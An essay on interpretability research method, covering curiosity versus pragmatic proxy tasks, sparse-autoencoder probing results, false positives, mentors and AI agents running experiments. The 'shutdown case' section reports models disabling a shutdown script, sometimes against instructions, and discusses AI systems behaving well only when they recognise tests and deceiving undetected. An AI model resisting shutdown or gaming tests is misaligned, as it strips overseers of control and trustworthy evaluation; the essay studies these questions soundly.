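Philosophers disagree about using imagined scenarios to learn about reality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) explains. Such scenarios have had at least one success in AI, where people worried for years about models recognising tests before anyone saw much of this behaviour. But successes are easier to remember than failures, so the overall record is hard to judge.

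### How long to follow curiosity

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the DeepMind team's pragmatic turn in the comments on its December 2025 announcement. He argued that asking researchers for a theory of impact and for results within ten years steers them away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer even aspires to solve the central problem, though he later added that he mainly had other parts of the field in mind.

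Nanda and his co-authors had anticipated the objection in the post and wrote that it might be true. They disagree about how much curiosity-driven work is worth, but they want some fraction of the field to do it. They think it attracts too many people because researchers enjoy it, so the marginal researcher (roughly, the next person choosing what to work on) should move towards pragmatism. They also admit that they find it pretty hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which leaves a gap in their reply because advice for the marginal researcher depends on what everyone else is doing.

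Ngo's examples don't clearly favour theory over experiment, either. A commenter under Xu's post made much the same complaint about Xu's advice that theorists should have concrete progress to show every few days or weeks. Darwin spent five years exploring as a naturalist on the Beagle, which looks like a very long version of Nanda's exploration stage. After he noticed that species change, he took about another year and a half to work out why, with little to show for much of that time. A two-week check-in of the kind the DeepMind team recommends might have discouraged him. But Darwin is a selected example, because naturalists who spent years at sea and found nothing are mostly forgotten.

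### The shutdown case

Both styles can help explain a puzzle from 2025. Researchers had an AI model solve maths problems in a computer terminal, running a command to get each new one. Before it had finished the set, they warned it that running the command again would shut it down. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was in the same terminal. Some models did, occasionally even after the researchers had asked them to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, which theorists had long predicted, arguing that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running until it achieves that goal.

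Nanda's team began investigating Gemini 2.5 Pro with the method that took the least effort, reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. The model seemed confused. It couldn't follow both its instructions to finish the problems and its instructions to accept shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the team rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without needing to examine any activations.

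If a strong drive to survive had been overriding Gemini's instructions, a clearer prompt should have made little difference, so the result is good evidence against that explanation for this model in this setting. How literally to take "always" depends on the number of runs, since even 100 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resisted with the clarified prompt. Nanda's team couldn't look inside those models because OpenAI hasn't published their parameters. The team speculates that a model trained for coding may treat a script it can disable as a puzzle to solve.

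It's also debatable whether Gemini's behaviour was a false alarm. The theorists' argument requires only that an AI care enough about finishing something, not that it value its own survival. A model that disables a script so it can finish its maths problems fits that description fairly well, even if a clearer instruction is enough to stop it. More runs wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement is over what should count as self-preservation.

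Applying Christiano's exercise to future systems takes a minute. The proposal is to tell the AI that shutdown takes precedence, and the failure story is a system that can tell when people are testing it. Such a system might comply in every test whether or not it would comply when it mattered, so passing would give no information about whether it would. But nobody could have learned from this story that conflicting instructions had confused Gemini 2.5 Pro.

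## When quick experiments mislead

A test can also be uninformative because it measures the wrong thing. This happened to Nanda's team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's components had meanings, researchers could look at any activation and list the concepts in it. But the team couldn't directly check whether they did, because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the components with.

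The team relied on two other numbers, reconstruction error and sparsity. An autoencoder rebuilds each set of activations from the few components active at that moment. Reconstruction error is the difference between the rebuilt version and the original, and sparsity is how few components the autoencoder uses. Using more components lowers the error, so the team counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error with the same number of components. The team found several. But an error of zero was unrealistic, and nobody knew whether a somewhat lower error made the components any more likely to mean something. In his December 2025 talk, Nanda called these "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

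*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates how poor a guide reconstruction can be. The researchers built artificial data from known features so they could check which ones the autoencoders found. Three of the four leading designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features.

### Testing autoencoders on practical tasks

Nanda's team learned more once it asked what autoencoders let people do that they couldn't do otherwise. In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They made the task hard by adding jailbreaks (text meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful prompts and by making harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained their probes with some of these tricks and tested them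 on others.

Probes built on autoencoder components handled unfamiliar jailbreaks worse than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The researchers had expected them to do better, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful components should have less opportunity to pick up accidental clues in the training data. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, meaning it almost always rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe using a single component couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

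In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, with Nanda as senior author, asked a similar question across 113 datasets. They trained probes in several ordinary ways, picked whichever did best on validation data, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final test score. On average it didn't, even with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. They also compared eight autoencoder designs released over about 14 months and found no statistically significant improvement from older to newer designs.

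Their results also show how much depends on the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. When every probe used only the last word or word fragment of a text, autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use the whole text but the baseline still used only the end. It fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text too. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly "initially tricked" them, and that the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

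Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, doubts that these experiments test what autoencoders are for. He thinks even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise much better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that might be false however good the autoencoder is. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, saying they have become more confused about whether even an ideal autoencoder should do better. Nanda replied that his change of mind didn't rest on the harmful-intent result alone. He said autoencoders had also failed several other practical tests and had many known defects, and their few successes looked niche or contrived.

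Marks's objection seems right about any single probing result. Nanda's combined case is stronger, because if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. His team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but didn't abandon the tool, which it found quite good at suggesting hypotheses when nobody knows what to look for. In the harmful-intent project, one autoencoder component responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the data before comparing the probes, which probably helped the linear probe too.

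The early work wasn't entirely wasted, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their tests on autoencoders that Nanda's team had trained and released. But Nanda's team could have asked much earlier what a lower reconstruction error would show, and answering that takes thought more than another experiment.

### Proxy tasks and their risks

The team's remedy is to choose a proxy task and ask beforehand whether success on it would persuade them that they were closer to their goal. If it wouldn't, they look for another. In curiosity-driven work the task can come later, after researchers have explored freely for a fixed period. They then try to show that what they found makes something possible or predicts something they can check. Nanda's team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Researchers should set the end date for exploration in advance, and ideally discuss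 the results with someone outside the project. If they have no proxy task by then, they can extend the period, but the team recommends doing this only once.

A proxy task can go wrong in the same way as reconstruction error. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when its written reasoning contains something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people without writing that it plans to. Researchers who keep improving their score may just be learning the benchmark's quirks. The team advises them to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without serving the goal, and to test on different kinds of data.

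Choosing the task after seeing the results is also risky, because a researcher who tries ten tasks and reports the one that worked has had ten chances to get a good result by luck. The team allows researchers to choose the task afterwards, which is reasonable for finding ideas, but they then need fresh evidence that the result holds.

Jack Lindsey, who leads related work at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. His team prefers to play with a model's internals until they understand what is going on. Nanda and his co-authors think the team is unusually successful at this, but they don't expect most readers to be able to rely so little on objective tasks. They often recommend that less experienced researchers start with a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and change it if what they learn makes another task look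 better.

### Results that look meaningful

Someone who makes a new plot every few minutes can look at 20 comparisons in an afternoon. Suppose there is nothing to find, and each comparison has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons that use the same activations usually aren't independent, which changes the 64%, but the average number of false positives is still 20 × 0.05 = 1.

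A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.25% for each of the 20 tests, the chance of any false positive falls to about 5%, but real effects become harder to detect.

When a test takes minutes, researchers can also guard against lucky results fairly quickly by repeating the experiments that worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of the 20 ideas are true and that the test detects a true idea 80% of the time. On average this gives 1.6 true positives and 0.9 false ones, so more than a third of the positive results are wrong. If the researcher repeats each positive test on fresh data, which takes two or three extra tests on average, only about 3% of the results that pass twice are wrong.

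Repeating an experiment doesn't help when something other than the hypothesized cause reliably produces the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for the number of them.

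The 2025 paper describes similar experiments with BERT, an older language model. In the first, the model's weights were random, so it had learned nothing. Some summaries of its activations still correlated with whether 300 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations.

The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on quick probes. Linear probes on the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing, at every layer. But when the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on 100 versions of BERT with random weights, none of the trained model's layers did significantly better than the random versions. A random network scrambles its input but still passes along much of the information about which words were in it, and a word like "terrible" is a strong clue to sentiment.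 The probe therefore shows that sentiment can be read off BERT's activations, but not that BERT learned to work out sentiment. The trained model's lead over the random ones did grow in its later layers, however.

Autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had another language model describe when each autoencoder component was active, and scored each description by how well it predicted the component's activity on other text. For the largest model, the trained and random versions got similar scores. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of consistent word representations, and the scores fell nearly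 to chance.

Components from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The score didn't capture this difference, so a researcher who saw only the good scores might conclude that the autoencoder had found concepts the model learned in training, even when it hadn't. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, so the score is sometimes useful. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing with random networks and measuring how abstract the components are.

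These checks can be quick too. Twenty random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level, because the chance of the trained network beating all of them by luck is at most 1 in 21. Some of the other controls in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* require running the model only once. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

During exploration, Nanda is happy for a researcher to study a single prompt in depth. Once there is a hypothesis to test, he wants numbers, strong baselines, and randomly chosen examples, because it is very easy to pick flattering ones by accident. One good example is enough if the claim is only that such examples exist. He also wants researchers to look regularly for rival explanations and ask whether each result was more likely under one than another. He warns that they can't list every possible explanation,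 so they should usually put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

Nanda estimates, from his experience of reading papers rather than from a count, that at least half are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often sees a simple, boring explanation for a paper's results that the authors never tested. He also thinks telling people to try harder to be sceptical doesn't work very well, so checking for such explanations has to be part of the routine.

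Nanda tolerates false beliefs during exploration on the assumption that a researcher who gathers lots of varied information will soon notice a mistake. The variety of that information matters as much as the speed of gathering it. Fifty more autoencoders with good description scores wouldn't have exposed the problem that Heap and colleagues found, but one autoencoder trained on a random network might have.

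### When experiments are slow

If an experiment takes a month, it may be better to ask somebody first. One researcher, who interviewed Nanda and others about research skill, points out that a mentor can give detailed feedback on ten ideas in an hour. A month has about 720 hours, so the mentor can assess ideas roughly 7,000 times as fast as month-long experiments can test them. This overstates the mentor's advantage because it counts nights and weekends, when the researcher wouldn't be working.

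A mentor can judge an idea quickly because they have seen many similar ideas succeed or fail. For the same reason, they are less reliable than an experiment when an idea is new, and they can't see inside a network by thinking about it. The experts who disagreed about Othello-GPT had plenty of experience. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure measures agreement rather than correctness, and it would probably be lower for ordinary proposals, because Anthropic deliberately looked for pairs on which people agree.

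Even so, unreliable advice can save a lot of time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of ten ideas are good and that a mentor judges each idea correctly three-quarters of the time. Testing all ten takes ten months and finds both good ideas. Testing only those the mentor likes takes 3.5 months on average and finds 1.5 good ideas. That is more than twice as many good ideas per month, but it misses one in four of them. If each experiment took an hour, the mentor would save less than a day, and testing everything would make more sense. A mentor's judgement is therefore most useful to people whose experiments are slow.

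Nanda warns that researchers who are sloppy to save time can introduce bugs that waste more time later. A bug can also make a good idea look bad. If a beginner accidentally pairs each activation with the wrong label, the probe will fail, and they may drop the idea after two hours, as the rules of thumb suggest. Beginners are more at risk of this because they don't yet know what a plausible result looks like. Nanda would rather they save time by choosing better experiments than by rushing.

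### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents offer another way to save researchers time on many experiments, because they can write the code, run it and report back while the researcher does something else. They are also getting good at deciding what to run. Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so coding skill couldn't explain the differences between models. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline.

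The standard is close to Nanda's information per hour, but it counts computing instead of the researcher's time. A model that matches an expert's score with half the experimental computing is rated as having twice the experimental taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this measure, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average human attempt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small or very large.

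TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't measure whether the model would choose a good one itself. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the experimenters compared with work published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but were far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison is weaker evidence of bad judgement, since a proposal can be good even if nobody published anything like it.

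Cheap agents strengthen the case for testing early, because they let researchers test more ideas with less effort than an hour of thought would take. They also produce many more false positives. An agent that tests 1,000 false ideas at the 5% level will report about 50 discoveries, and checking them at an hour each would take a person more than a working week. If the agent reports only its best result, the person may not know about the other 999. So it makes sense to have agents record every test they run, and to withhold some data from them until the end.

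Agents can also do much of the checking. They can repeat a test on fresh data or train a hundred probes on random networks overnight. Deciding whether a measure is meaningful is harder to delegate. An agent told to reduce reconstruction error in early 2024 might have done it faster than Nanda's team, but the team would have learned just as little about whether autoencoders were useful.

This kind of judgement may not stay scarce for long. On TasteVal, the best models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores on the same problems still double about every 14.6 months.
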